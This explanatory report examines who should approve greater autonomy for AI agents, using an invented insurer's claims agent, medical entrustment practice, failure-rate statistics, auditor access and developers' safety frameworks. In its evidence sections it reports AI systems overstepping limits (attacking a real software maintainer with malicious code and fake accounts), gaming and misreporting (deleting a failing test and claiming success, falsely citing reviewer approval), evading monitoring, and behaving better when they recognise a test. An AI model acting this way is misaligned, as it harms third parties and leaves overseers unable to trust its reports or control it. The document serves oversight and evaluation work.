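# Who decides when an AI system has earned more autonomy?

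## What is being decided when an AI system gets more autonomy?

An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that takes actions as well as answering questions. It may search the web, run code, edit files, send messages or move money. Its autonomy is how far it may act without a person approving or directing each step. People increase its autonomy when they let it take more steps, or more serious ones, before it has to ask. Four parties could decide that an agent is ready for this: the developer that built it, the organisation that uses it, an outside assessor or a government regulator. They differ in what they know about the system, what they gain from approving more autonomy, and what they lose if that decision is wrong.

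The running example is an invented insurer whose AI agent handles 40,000 claims a year. The agent reads each claim, checks it against the policy and proposes a sum, and a person approves every payment. The insurer's managers now propose to let the agent pay claims of up to $1,000 without approval. On the day they make the change, only the agent's permission will differ, and its model, tools and error rate will be the same as the day before.

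### Capability, autonomy and authorisation

Capability is what a system can do, regardless of what it is permitted to do. Authorisation is giving it permission. Certification is a formal judgement that a system meets a stated standard for a stated use. Certification and authorisation can each happen without the other. An outside firm might certify that the claims agent values small claims accurately while the insurer still approves each payment by hand, or the insurer might remove the approval step without any certificate.

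Feng, McDonald and Zhang's central argument in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) is that autonomy is a design decision, which a developer can make separately from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and even an agent whose only tool is a calculator has high autonomy if it runs in the background all day with nobody watching.

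Other researchers define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, including Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* and Lassiter and Bent (2026) in *Defining AI Agents*. Lassiter and Bent's survey also found that researchers still have no standard definition of an agent. The definition of autonomy affects who gets to decide, because a laboratory can measure a capacity and report a number, but somebody has to decide whether to grant a permission, even if test results can inform that decision. The insurer's question is about permission, so this report uses "autonomy" in that sense from here on.

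### The five levels

Feng and colleagues sort agents by the role left to the user, meaning the person or AI system that made the request. To show that this role can vary on its own, they keep the agent and the request the same. The agent can operate a computer, browse the web, run code and write documents. It is asked to explain how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022, and it can handle that request in five ways.

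| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on demand, for instance with search terms or summaries | Plans and runs the whole job |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does its share of the work | Edits the plan and takes over any task at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and works alone for long stretches, and asks for advice and preferences | Gives feedback, pauses the agent and requests changes |
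| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it gets stuck or reaches a consequential action | Approves or rejects, supplies passwords, and lists in advance which actions need approval |
| 5 | Observer | Makes every decision and works around obstacles | Reads the activity logs and uses an emergency off-switch |

The claims agent is now at level 4, where it does the work and a person approves the step that matters. The insurer should not assume that this arrangement is the safe one, because the approval may be a weaker check than it appears. Forty thousand claims a year is about 160 per working day, so one person approving all of them in eight-hour days would have three minutes for each. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems of level 4, along with the possibility that an agent with aims contrary to its user's could exploit an inattentive approver to gain more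 autonomy. They add that when a level 4 agent needs only a simple click to bring about some outcome, its risks are close to those of a level 5 agent.

The proposed change would leave the agent at level 4, because the user of a level 4 agent specifies which actions need approval, and the insurer would only be shortening that list. But the same change would move the agent up a step on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, which they adapt from the one engineers use for self-driving cars. The agent would go from "intermediate" autonomy, where a person makes the critical decisions, to "high" autonomy, where the system does everything by itself in certain circumstances and a person oversees the rest.

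Neither scale reflects how much money is involved, so an agent that may pay $1,000 on its own could have the same level on both scales as one that may pay $100,000. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel address this by treating an agent's power to affect its surroundings as a separate dimension, which they call efficacy. They contrast an AI financial adviser that recommends trades with one that executes trades worth millions of dollars. The levels are a good shorthand for what is left for people to do, but they are too coarse to be what anyone approves, because an approval has to specify the action, the limit and the setting.

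### The autonomy certificate

Feng and colleagues go part of the way towards this by proposing autonomy certificates. A certificate would be a digital document stating the highest level of autonomy at which a particular agent may operate. It would apply to one technical specification (the model, the prompts, the tools) and one operating environment. An outside body would issue it, and they mention government agencies such as the UK AI Security Institute, nonprofits such as the testing organisation METR, and for-profit companies as candidates.

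To get a certificate, the developer would give the outside body a working copy of the agent for private testing, along with an "autonomy case", a documented argument that the agent behaves at a given level of autonomy and no higher. The autonomy case is modeled on the safety case, in which a developer argues from evidence that a system is safe in a given setting. The body would then run its own tests. It would issue the certificate if the results supported the autonomy case, and otherwise ask for a revised agent or a revised case. Other developers and other agents could read the certificate in the agent's metadata.

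The certificate is tied to a specification and an environment because an agent's behaviour towards its user depends on both. An agent given a new tool that can alter a database will face new situations in which it ought to ask first, and moving it from a document editor to a shared whiteboard creates new tasks to pass back and forth. Any such change can invalidate the certificate, so the developer would have to apply again, perhaps by a quicker route if the update was minor. The insurer's agent would need to be certified again after a new model version or an extension from travel claims to motor claims.

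The certificate would put a ceiling on how independently the agent behaves, but it would not be evidence that the agent does its work well. An agent that reliably stops and asks before paying could hold a level 4 certificate and still be a poor judge of claims. Applying would also be awkward in practice, because the developer would have to describe an operating environment that belongs to the insurer, and a developer with fifty insurers as customers would have fifty environments to describe.

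Feng and colleagues set out to separate an agent's autonomy from its capability, but the method they sketch for finding its autonomy level mixes the two. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it reaches a chosen success rate on all of them, it counts as level 5. Otherwise, a user joins in, at first only to approve and reject, then to give advice, and so on until the agent reaches the target. The least help it needs to get there determines its level. But an agent may need help because its developer built it to ask, or because it is too weak to finish alone, and the level does not distinguish these cases.

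### Four jobs and four parties

Approval involves four jobs: producing evidence by running tests and keeping records, judging whether that evidence is good enough, granting permission, and withdrawing it if the agent gets worse or its circumstances change. One party can do all four, or several can share them. Under the certificate proposal, the developer produces most of the evidence, and the outside body adds tests and judges the evidence. Withdrawal gets the least attention. The developer is supposed to come back when it changes the agent, but Feng and colleagues assign nobody to watch a certified agent at work.

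The four parties who might do these jobs are as follows.

- The developer is the company that trains the model or builds the AI system. It knows how the system works and how it did in testing, and it has a product to sell.
- The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to work and sets its permissions, here the insurer. It sees the real claims, and it saves staff time if the agent works alone.
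- A third-party assessor is an outside body that tests or audits a system or company and is neither its developer nor its deployer. It depends on others for access, and often for its fee.
- A regulator is a public authority with legal power to permit, restrict or penalise.

Conflicts of interest and auditor capture can both distort the judgement. A person has a conflict of interest when they have a stake in the outcome that could bias their judgement. A manager whose bonus depends on cutting the cost of claims has one from the start, however honest the manager is. Auditor capture happens gradually, as an auditor comes to serve the party it audits instead of those who rely on the audit, for example because that party decides each year whether to rehire the auditor.

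### How hospitals decide that a trainee may act alone

Medicine has the clearest procedure for granting autonomy to people who have earned it. A trainee doctor first watches, then treats patients with a senior colleague in the room, and eventually treats them alone. In 2005 Olle ten Cate, now a professor of medical education in Utrecht, proposed that training programmes decide one task at a time when a trainee can work alone. Each task is an "entrustable professional activity", such as "managing patients with cataract", which a programme can hand over entirely once the trainee has shown the competence to do it unsupervised.

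*The recommended description of an entrustable professional activity* (ten Cate and Taylor, 2020) sets out five levels of supervision. At level 1 the trainee only observes. At level 2 the trainee acts with a supervisor in the room, and at level 3 with a supervisor quickly available. At level 4 the trainee practises unsupervised, and at level 5 the trainee supervises others. The guide also recommends a full written description of each activity, including its limits, what could go wrong, what evidence the decision needs, and how soon the permission should lapse if the doctor stops practising the task. Such a description is far more specific than a level number and would suit the claims agent well.

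A trainee needs more than skill to earn permission to act. In ten Cate's *Entrustment as Assessment* (2016), an entrustment decision combines a judgement of ability with the right to act, and also considers the trainee's integrity, reliability and humility. Evidence should come from several sources. At Utrecht's medical school, for most of the smaller activities, a student needs two satisfactory observations and two satisfactory structured discussions before moving to indirect supervision. Ten Cate and Taylor warn against treating such counts as a formula. They cite a study of trainees learning colonoscopy, where the customary rule was 140 supervised procedures before independence, but the trainees did not all succeed 90% of the time until they had done 500.

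In the United States, each hospital residency programme must have a clinical competency committee of at least three teaching faculty. According to the accreditation council's guidebook, *Clinical Competency Committees* (2017), by Andolsek, Padmore and colleagues, the committee reviews every resident's evaluations twice a year and advises the programme director, who makes the final decision. So supervisors produce the evidence, a committee judges it, and a director grants permission. Here too, withdrawing permission is the weak point. Ten Cate and Taylor note that a programme can set an expiry date but cannot penalise a graduate who resumes a task after years without practice.

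The procedure does not guarantee that doctors are ready when they start to work alone. *Longitudinal Assessment of Resident Performance Using Entrustable Professional Activities* (Schumacher, West and colleagues, 2020) reports committee ratings for 1,987 residents at 23 paediatric programmes. For 8 of the 17 activities, the committees judged at least 90% of residents ready to practise unsupervised by the end of residency. The share was lower for the other nine, including common behavioural and mental health problems, where it was 58%.

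Someone can also be ready to work alone without having permission. Ten Cate and Schumacher (2022), in *Entrustable professional activities versus competencies and skills*, describe trainees whose programme judges them fit to work alone, though the rules still require supervision. Marshall University's *Graded and Progressive Responsibility and Supervision of Residents*, a local policy, keeps all first-year residents under supervision regardless of talent. Ten Cate and Schumacher also describe programmes that presume residents are ready once they reach a certain stage, without anyone making a decision.

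The decision depends partly on who makes it. *Beyond the Numbers*, a study of internship training, lists the supervisor's own inclination to trust and the relationship between supervisor and trainee among the factors that affect the decision. When the evidence against a struggling trainee is thin, ten Cate and Taylor write, promotion becomes the default. An insurer that has already paid for an AI agent could easily default to giving it more autonomy in the same way.

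Medical educators have begun to apply the idea to AI. *Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Gin, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2025), which ten Cate co-authored, proposes an entrustment scale for AI tools in the training of health professionals. *Generative Language Models in Medical Education* (Patil, Karabacak and colleagues, 2026) ranks the uses of AI in medical schools by the damage an unreviewed error would do, and rules out some uses, such as unreviewed grading and admissions.

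Patil and colleagues also acknowledge where the comparison with trainees fails. A trainee learns from a supervisor's corrections and is morally accountable for the result. They point out that neither is true of an AI system, and that it may get worse without warning when its developer updates the model. A doctor's good record is a reason to trust the same doctor next year, but the claims agent's record belongs to one version of the agent, so the insurer would have to check the next version afresh. The agent also differs in scale, because a fault can repeat across thousands of claims before anyone notices a pattern.

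### Who could approve the insurer's change today?

The insurer could approve it alone unless a local rule forbids that. Its managers already decide how large a claim a human employee may settle without a second signature, and setting the agent's $1,000 limit in software is the same sort of decision.

The developer has an indirect say, because it could design the product so that a person must approve every payment, or forbid unsupervised payments in its contract. An outside assessor has a say only if somebody hires one, and the autonomy certificate is only a proposal, so the insurer need not wait for it. An insurance regulator has powers over how insurers treat their customers and might ask questions afterwards, but the insurer doesn't need its approval before the agent pays its first claim.

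The insurer would then do all four jobs. Its staff would gather whatever evidence they thought sufficient, and its managers would judge it, grant the permission and decide whether to revoke it. Others may bear some of the losses from a wrong decision, but the savings would go to the insurer, and the managers judging the agent would also report those savings.

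## What evidence would show that a system is ready, and who can see it?

The insurer already has some evidence. Its agent has been proposing payments for months, and a person has approved or corrected each one. If those records show no mistakes on small claims, the agent may be ready to pay them without approval. But a clean record is weaker evidence than most people expect, and the developer has much of the information that could strengthen it.

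### How much a clean record supports

Suppose the insurer counts a failure whenever the agent proposes a sum more than $50 above or below the amount due under the policy, and finds none in the agent's last 3,000 small claims. An agent that sometimes fails could still get through 3,000 claims by luck. If it fails on each claim with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in n claims is (1 − p)^n.

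To account for luck, statisticians find the failure rate p at which n trials without a failure would happen only 5% of the time. They solve (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This approximation of the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is called the rule of three.

| Claims without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time to collect them | Failures a year still possible |
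|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 4 weeks | 40 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9 months | 4 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 7½ years | 0.4, or two in five years |

The times are correct only if all 40,000 of the year's claims fall under the $1,000 limit. If only half do, the insurer waits twice as long.

Whether an error rate of 1 in 1,000 is good enough depends partly on how often people make errors. If the insurer's own staff get one small claim in 200 wrong, 600 claims without an error would suggest that the agent does no worse. But an insurer that wants to promise customers no more than one error in 100,000 claims cannot confirm that rate in a useful time by watching the agent work.

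If the agent fails once, the insurer can still support the same 1 in 1,000, but it needs about 4,740 claims to do so. It also has to count every claim it tried. An agent whose true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of handling 3,000 claims without a failure, so if somebody runs fourteen separate batches of that size, there is about an even chance that at least one has no failures. An assessor who sees only that batch will think the agent is better than it is.

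The calculation also assumes that someone would have noticed any failure. An approver with three minutes per claim will miss some. If approvers catch a share d of the failures, the bound becomes 3/(d × n), so at d = ½ the 3,000 apparently clean claims support a bound of only 1 in 500. The insurer could estimate d by slipping claims with known errors into the queue, or by having a second person value a sample of claims without seeing the agent's figure. It would need to keep doing this after the change, because customers complain about only some underpayments and hardly any overpayments.

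Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, because software tends to repeat its mistakes. Suppose the 3,000 claims contain invoices from 100 foreign clinics, each with its own layout, and the agent either reads a layout correctly every time or misreads it every time. The insurer has then run only 100 independent trials for this kind of error, and can conclude only that the agent misreads fewer than about 3% of layouts.

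A failure rate also doesn't reflect how bad the failures are. Forty scattered overpayments a year, none above $1,000, would cost the insurer at most $40,000. A fault that made the agent pay the full limit on every claim would cost up to $800,000 in one five-day week. Ordinary claims are a poor test for such a fault because they may all lack whatever triggers it. A daily cap on the agent's total payments would help more here than another 3,000 cases, and the insurer can impose one without knowing anything about the model.

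### When the evidence stops applying

The insurer collected its evidence while a person read every claim, and removing that step will change the claims people send in. Once people learn that claims under $1,000 are approved without human review, some will claim $950 or split a $3,000 loss into four claims. The old record contains few claims like these because dishonest claimants had little reason to make them when a person would read each one.

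Conditions can also change without anyone deciding to change them. In Shajari's *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), evidence counts towards an agent's permission only while it is both valid in itself and applicable to the current state of the agent and its surroundings. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent that its owners tested under certain assumptions about market volatility and liquidity. A market crash breaks those assumptions even though the model, strategy and tools are unchanged. The agent's permission should then shrink, perhaps to smaller trades, trades that a person approves, or recommendations only. For a travel insurer, the equivalent might be an airline's collapse, which would bring in thousands of claims of a type the agent has rarely handled.

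Shajari's proposed system records which evidence each permission rests on and which assumptions that evidence rests on, so that a change triggers a review of only the affected permissions. It also numbers each version of the agent's authority. If the agent queues a trade under version 41 and its limits shrink before the trade goes through, the gateway rejects the trade because version 42 is now in force. An insurer that pays claims in an overnight batch would need a similar check to stop payments queued in the afternoon under a limit that its managers had withdrawn by evening.

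Shajari tested the system only in simulated trading, and it depends on someone writing down the right assumptions beforehand. The distinction is useful even without the software. The certificate that Feng and colleagues propose already includes an entry for the operating environment. For the claims agent, that entry could list the mix of claims, the countries and the daily volume that the evidence covers.

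Model updates are the most regular cause of stale evidence. According to METR's list of publications, Anthropic's Opus models went from version 4.6 to version 5.5 between a METR review in March 2026 and a METR evaluation that September. An insurer that changed models every six months would see about 20,000 claims per version. Even if the system handled every claim without a failure, that would support only a failure rate below roughly 1 in 6,700, and the count would start again with the next version. Live evidence on any single version therefore could not establish the 1 in 100,000 rate in the table.

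The insurer can speed things up by replaying years of old claims through the new version, which might take only days. This is well worth doing because it will catch many faults that an update introduces. But people decided the old claims, and if they got one in 200 wrong, most of the disagreements between a very good agent and the archive will be human errors. Somebody has to go through those disagreements by hand. Old claims also reflect past conditions, which may differ from current ones. Medical-device regulators have a procedure for approving planned updates in advance, but it also needs tests that each new version must pass.

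Some agents change without an update. Shajari's list of relevant changes includes the agent's stored memory, its learned skills and the other agents it delegates to. If the claims agent keeps notes on past cases and consults them, the system running in June is slightly different from the one that produced the January record.

### Behaviour in tests and behaviour in use

Tests can mislead simply because they score only what is easy to score. SWE-bench Verified uses automatic tests to decide whether an AI agent has solved real software problems. In March 2026, METR found that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed. A claims test that checks only the final sum would have the same weakness, since an agent can reach the right figure and still send the customer a letter that misstates the policy.

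A newer difficulty is that a model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If the model then behaves differently, certification tests may not show the insurer how it will handle real claims.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran into a version of this problem in 2026. To find out what advanced models can do, it tests them with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. On 28 July, during a routine test of hacking ability, its security staff noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in the test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. One of the models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

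In October AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, for which its researchers replayed the scenario. Mythos 5 did not attack less often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. So an assessor learns little about what an agent will do by asking it what would be wrong. Newer Claude models attacked less in the replay but also said more often that they were being tested. Their better behaviour might carry over to real work, or it might partly depend on their having spotted the test, and a certifier who saw only the lower attack rate could not tell which.

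Models are getting better at spotting tests in general. In research notes that METR published in November 2026, Girit, Hariharan and Shor had AI investigators examine 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models could increasingly tell the two groups apart. They often noticed that the setting looked fake or that the task was a honeypot, meaning a task that tests whether a model will take a tempting chance to misbehave.

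It is less clear how much this changes behaviour, though one small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a honeypot where it could cheat on its task, then added a line to the prompt saying that the setting was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which it cheated fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference, with 57% before and 53% after. If a system could recognise an assessor's test as easily as that line allowed, the assessor might certify it on the basis of a 7% cheating rate when the rate in actual use was 34%. The result comes from a couple of days' work on one artificial setting, and peralice calls it very tentative. The model was also told about the test, which is different from working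 it out for itself.

Anthropic has measured models' awareness of being tested at a larger scale, and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge scores each test transcript from 1 to 10 for signs of awareness. A score of 6 or more means that awareness appears to have shaped a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 scored that high in 43% of transcripts, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic does not report whether awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much. A certifier would need that figure. Test awareness is no obstacle to certification if the model acts the same whether or not it recognises a test, a property cheema calls evaluation invariance.

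If a model can recognise when it is being tested, it may behave differently when doing real work. The rule of three would then bound its failure rate only in tests, even after 300,000 tests without a failure, and running more tests would not solve this problem.

Records from real use avoid this difficulty, but somebody has to read them. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software, some from a public dataset and some from Zhang's own organisation, Transluce. About 2% of sessions contained a severe case of the agent overstating its success, and about 2% contained a severe case of it evading monitoring. One agent deleted a failing test it was supposed to convert, then reported the conversion as complete. Others falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. Coding is very different from valuing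 claims, so the insurer shouldn't assume a rate of 2%, but it should take its figures from the payment system and the policy files, not from the agent's own summaries.

The insurer is better placed than most to run a realistic test because it has a stream of real claims, which won't look fake to the agent. The agent can work on them while a person still approves each payment. But if its instructions mention the approver, it may treat a doubtful invoice differently than it would if it expected the money to go out at once. The insurer would only find out by checking a sample of payments after it stops requiring approval.

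### Kinds of access

The insurer could do everything described so far with its own records. Other evidence, such as the internal readings behind Anthropic's 43%, requires looking inside the model or the company that built it. Access, meaning what an assessor may see and test, comes in several kinds.

An assessor with query access can send the agent made-up claims and read the replies. Most outside audits of leading models worked this way in 2024, and Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that such access was not enough. An assessor limited to queries can count the errors that the queries trigger but has few ways to find out why they occur or what the queries missed. They recommended access to the model's inner workings and to related material, including documentation, data and the developer's own test results.

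Many current models produce a chain of thought, which is working text that comes before the answer. An assessor who can read it might learn whether the claims agent rejected an invoice because of an exclusion in the policy or because the clinic's name looked foreign. The text may also include a remark that the claim looks like a test. The absence of such a remark proves little, because a model can recognize a test without writing that it has. In that case, only tools that read the model's internal activity may be able to detect that it recognized the test.

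Those tools need access to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and which determine what the model does. An assessor with the weights can also retrain a copy of the model, for instance to find out whether a bad behaviour that has disappeared from tests comes back easily. Developers guard the weights closely because anyone who copies them has a copy of the product.

Internal records and training history can provide evidence that no test of the finished model can. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, shows why in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026). The paper lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the controls on itself or its successors.

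- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests found no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted it while at work inside the company.
- If the model's reasoning had turned to it, somebody would have noticed.

Only the claim about tests can be checked mainly by testing the model. To check the others, an assessor would have to examine how the developer trained the model, logs of the model's internal use, and the monitoring system. Interviews with staff can fill gaps in those records, such as why a team dropped a test or who reviewed an alarm and dismissed it.

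Outside assessors have often received a model only in its final version, shortly before public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is too late or too little. First, a developer may use a model internally long before release, and some of the worst risks may arise then. Second, many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. The third reason is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. Apollo cites a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and says the trouble arose much too early in development for a final test to have caught it. It proposes embedded evaluators, third-party assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's.

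### Assurance levels and METR's access

A reader who sees only that an outside body has assessed a model cannot tell which of these kinds of access the body had. In January 2026 AVERI, a nonprofit that works on standards for AI auditing, proposed four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, to describe how much confidence an audit can support. The lowest level is a time-limited audit of particular systems, with limited access and a good deal of reliance on the company's word, which is close to what the best outside testing already offered at the time. The second requires more non-public information and looks at the company as a whole. The highest is continuous verification that would hold up even if the company were trying to deceive the auditor, which countries might want before relying on a treaty. AVERI recommended the lowest level as a baseline for developers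 of the most advanced models, and the second as a near-term goal for the leaders among them.

A certificate for the claims agent would need to include both one of these levels, which describe the audit, and one of Feng and colleagues' five levels, which describe the agent. The statement "may pay up to $1,000 alone" is more credible when the assessor has examined live records than when the assessor has read only a marketing brochure.

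METR's recent work shows how much an assessor's access can vary, even with a single developer. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. In other projects, METR staff spent three weeks trying to get past the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and, later, OpenAI. At both companies they found new vulnerabilities that someone reading a description of the monitoring would have had little chance of finding.

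By October 2026, METR had moved on to embedded access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access", with the aim that evaluators understand the company's systems as well as the company does. This standard is demanding because it depends on what an employee can find out, not on a fixed list of documents. METR published its approach to risk assessment the same month, including terms on what it may disclose about redactions.

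OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

More access does not always produce a clear answer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out of a high-access project on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were quite uncertain how to combine it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, sees a more general problem in the lack of settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control.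 When a model does well on a published alignment benchmark, outsiders can hardly tell whether training simply taught it to do well on such benchmarks. Cotra therefore worries that people are talking about auditing before the science can support it. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a similar point in its title.

The insurer's decision is easier in this respect because an experienced claims handler can usually tell whether a payment matches the policy. Loss of control over advanced AI is much harder to measure, and METR and Apollo want most of their deep access for that purpose. The insurer would still benefit from their findings on whether the model underneath its agent tends to hide its mistakes.

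### What each party can see

The table sets out the position of the four parties in the insurance example before anyone makes special arrangements.

| Party | Sees by default | Lacks | Would need | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, training history, its own test results, the model's reasoning in those tests | Real claims, the correct payments, complaints, the insurer's current settings | Logs and outcomes from the insurer | Privacy of claimants; the insurer's trade secrets |
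| Deployer (the insurer) | Claims, corrections by approvers, payments, complaints | Weights, training history, failed tests, the reasons for a model update | Notice of every update, and the developer's relevant test results | The developer's trade secrets; few staff with the skill to judge the results |
| Third-party assessor | Published documents and whatever any customer can query | Internal records of both companies, and real claims | The model with its reasoning, complete test records, a sample of real claims, interviews with staff | Trade secrets, security and privacy, since both companies must agree to share |
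| Regulator | Published documents, complaints, reports that the law requires | A routine view of the agent's work or of the model's development | Legal power to demand records, and people who can interpret them | Skill and staff; limits on its powers; the duty to protect what it collects |

Developers most readily cite trade secrets as the obstacle to sharing evidence. Anthropic says that details of its computing and training are commercially sensitive, and that other information could help people who want to misuse its models. Its approach is to let evaluators see this material and publish their conclusions. In the November assessment, METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anyone relying on the assessment, such as an insurer choosing a model, would have to trust METR's interpretation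 of that evidence.

Security is a good reason for caution about outside access, because every outside body that holds a developer's secrets is another place to steal them from. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents in *Update on Security at METR*. In March 2026, attackers stole a key to publicly available models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. A small assessor with access to several developers' models would be an attractive target and might not have the money to defend itself.

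Privacy affects the insurer more than the developer. Travel claims contain medical reports and passport and bank details, which claimants did not provide for an AI company or an auditor to read. Removing names and dates helps, but it can make a claim look artificial, which is often how models recognise a test. The insurer could avoid this trade-off by letting an assessor run its tests on the insurer's own systems, so that the real claims stay there.

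Except for the developer, all the parties have few people with the skills to evaluate an AI system, and even the developer may know little about insurance. Governments have begun to develop these skills or get them from outside. AISI has its own testing staff, and *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) presents methods that the institute developed. METR provides technical assistance to the European AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models in the European Union. An insurance regulator that supervises a few hundred firms probably has nobody who could read a model's training records, though it may well have people who would spot a badly handled claim.

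For a limit of $1,000, the insurer might need little from outside the company. Its own claims are the best evidence of accuracy, provided it checks them properly. It also needs the developer to give notice before changing the model and to let it keep the old version until it has tested the new one on its archived claims.

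## Should the developer decide?

The developer knows the model underneath the claims agent better than anyone, although it rarely sees the claims. It also has practice at a related decision. If it is one of the largest AI companies, it will have worked through its safety framework before releasing the model. A safety framework is a written procedure for deciding whether a model is safe enough to train further, use internally or sell.

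These frameworks address only very large harms. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), harm counts as "severe" only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. If a fault made the claims agent overpay by $800,000 in a week, the loss would be less than 1/100,000 of that threshold. The insurer therefore can't treat a model's release as evidence that the agent is ready to pay claims. But the frameworks show how developers judge their own systems when the stakes are highest. They are also directly relevant to autonomy, because developers use the same models inside their own companies.

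### Who signs off at three developers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, and the company was still applying it in September 2026.

| Developer | Who assesses | Who signs off | Who can overrule | Does it cover use inside the company? |
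|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff experts, who write a Risk Report every three to six months | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | No routine veto; the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case relies heavily on comparison with rivals | Yes, for models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, including any that do large-scale, fully autonomous research |
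| OpenAI | Staff testers, then a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders | The chief executive or a delegate | The board of directors | Yes, for significant agents that substantially advance what AI can do |
| Google DeepMind | Staff, with outside experts as needed | A Launch Review forum, for model releases | A council of senior managers and Alphabet directors complements the forum | Partly: for "high-risk" internal use of models that are strong at AI research or may be misaligned |

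The Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of Anthropic's policy, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees meant to keep the company to its public mission. Normally, the chief executive and the officer approve the Risk Report before the board and the trust receive it.

OpenAI gives its board more explicit power by allowing it to reverse decisions. The company's Safety Advisory Group has limited power. It only makes recommendations, and the chief executive can decide without it. The chief executive or a delegate also appoints its members for one year at a time.

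The entries for Google's forum and council come from Google (2026), which describes both bodies as part of a wider system of launch reviews. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, is positive about several of the April changes but calls the new governance section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement.

### Autonomy inside the company

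A developer that lets its own agents write code and run experiments is making the same decision as the insurer, on a much larger scale. According to Anthropic's policy, this use deserves particular attention because an AI system that works throughout an AI company might be able to manipulate how the company trains the system's successors, or tamper with the evidence the company uses to judge whether they are safe.

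Public scrutiny of these decisions can come after the model is already in use. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public. If the company starts using such a model between two Risk Reports, the next report must explain how it made the decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

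OpenAI's framework sets formal thresholds for three kinds of capability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) but none for autonomy itself. An earlier version also tracked "model autonomy", but in 2025 OpenAI split up that category and moved "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, to a list of research topics. A model needs a report on safeguards against misalignment if it reaches a high level in one of the three tracked areas, but not merely because it works alone for longer.

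A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, goes further by including three tiers for the risk of losing control of a model. The tiers depend on how long the model can work alone and how well it can deceive. A model at the top tier outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, works unaided for long periods, and can hide an attempt to escape control. OpenAI describes most of this scale as exploratory. It applies the framework to internal use in only some cases, where the risk is that a model will get around oversight.

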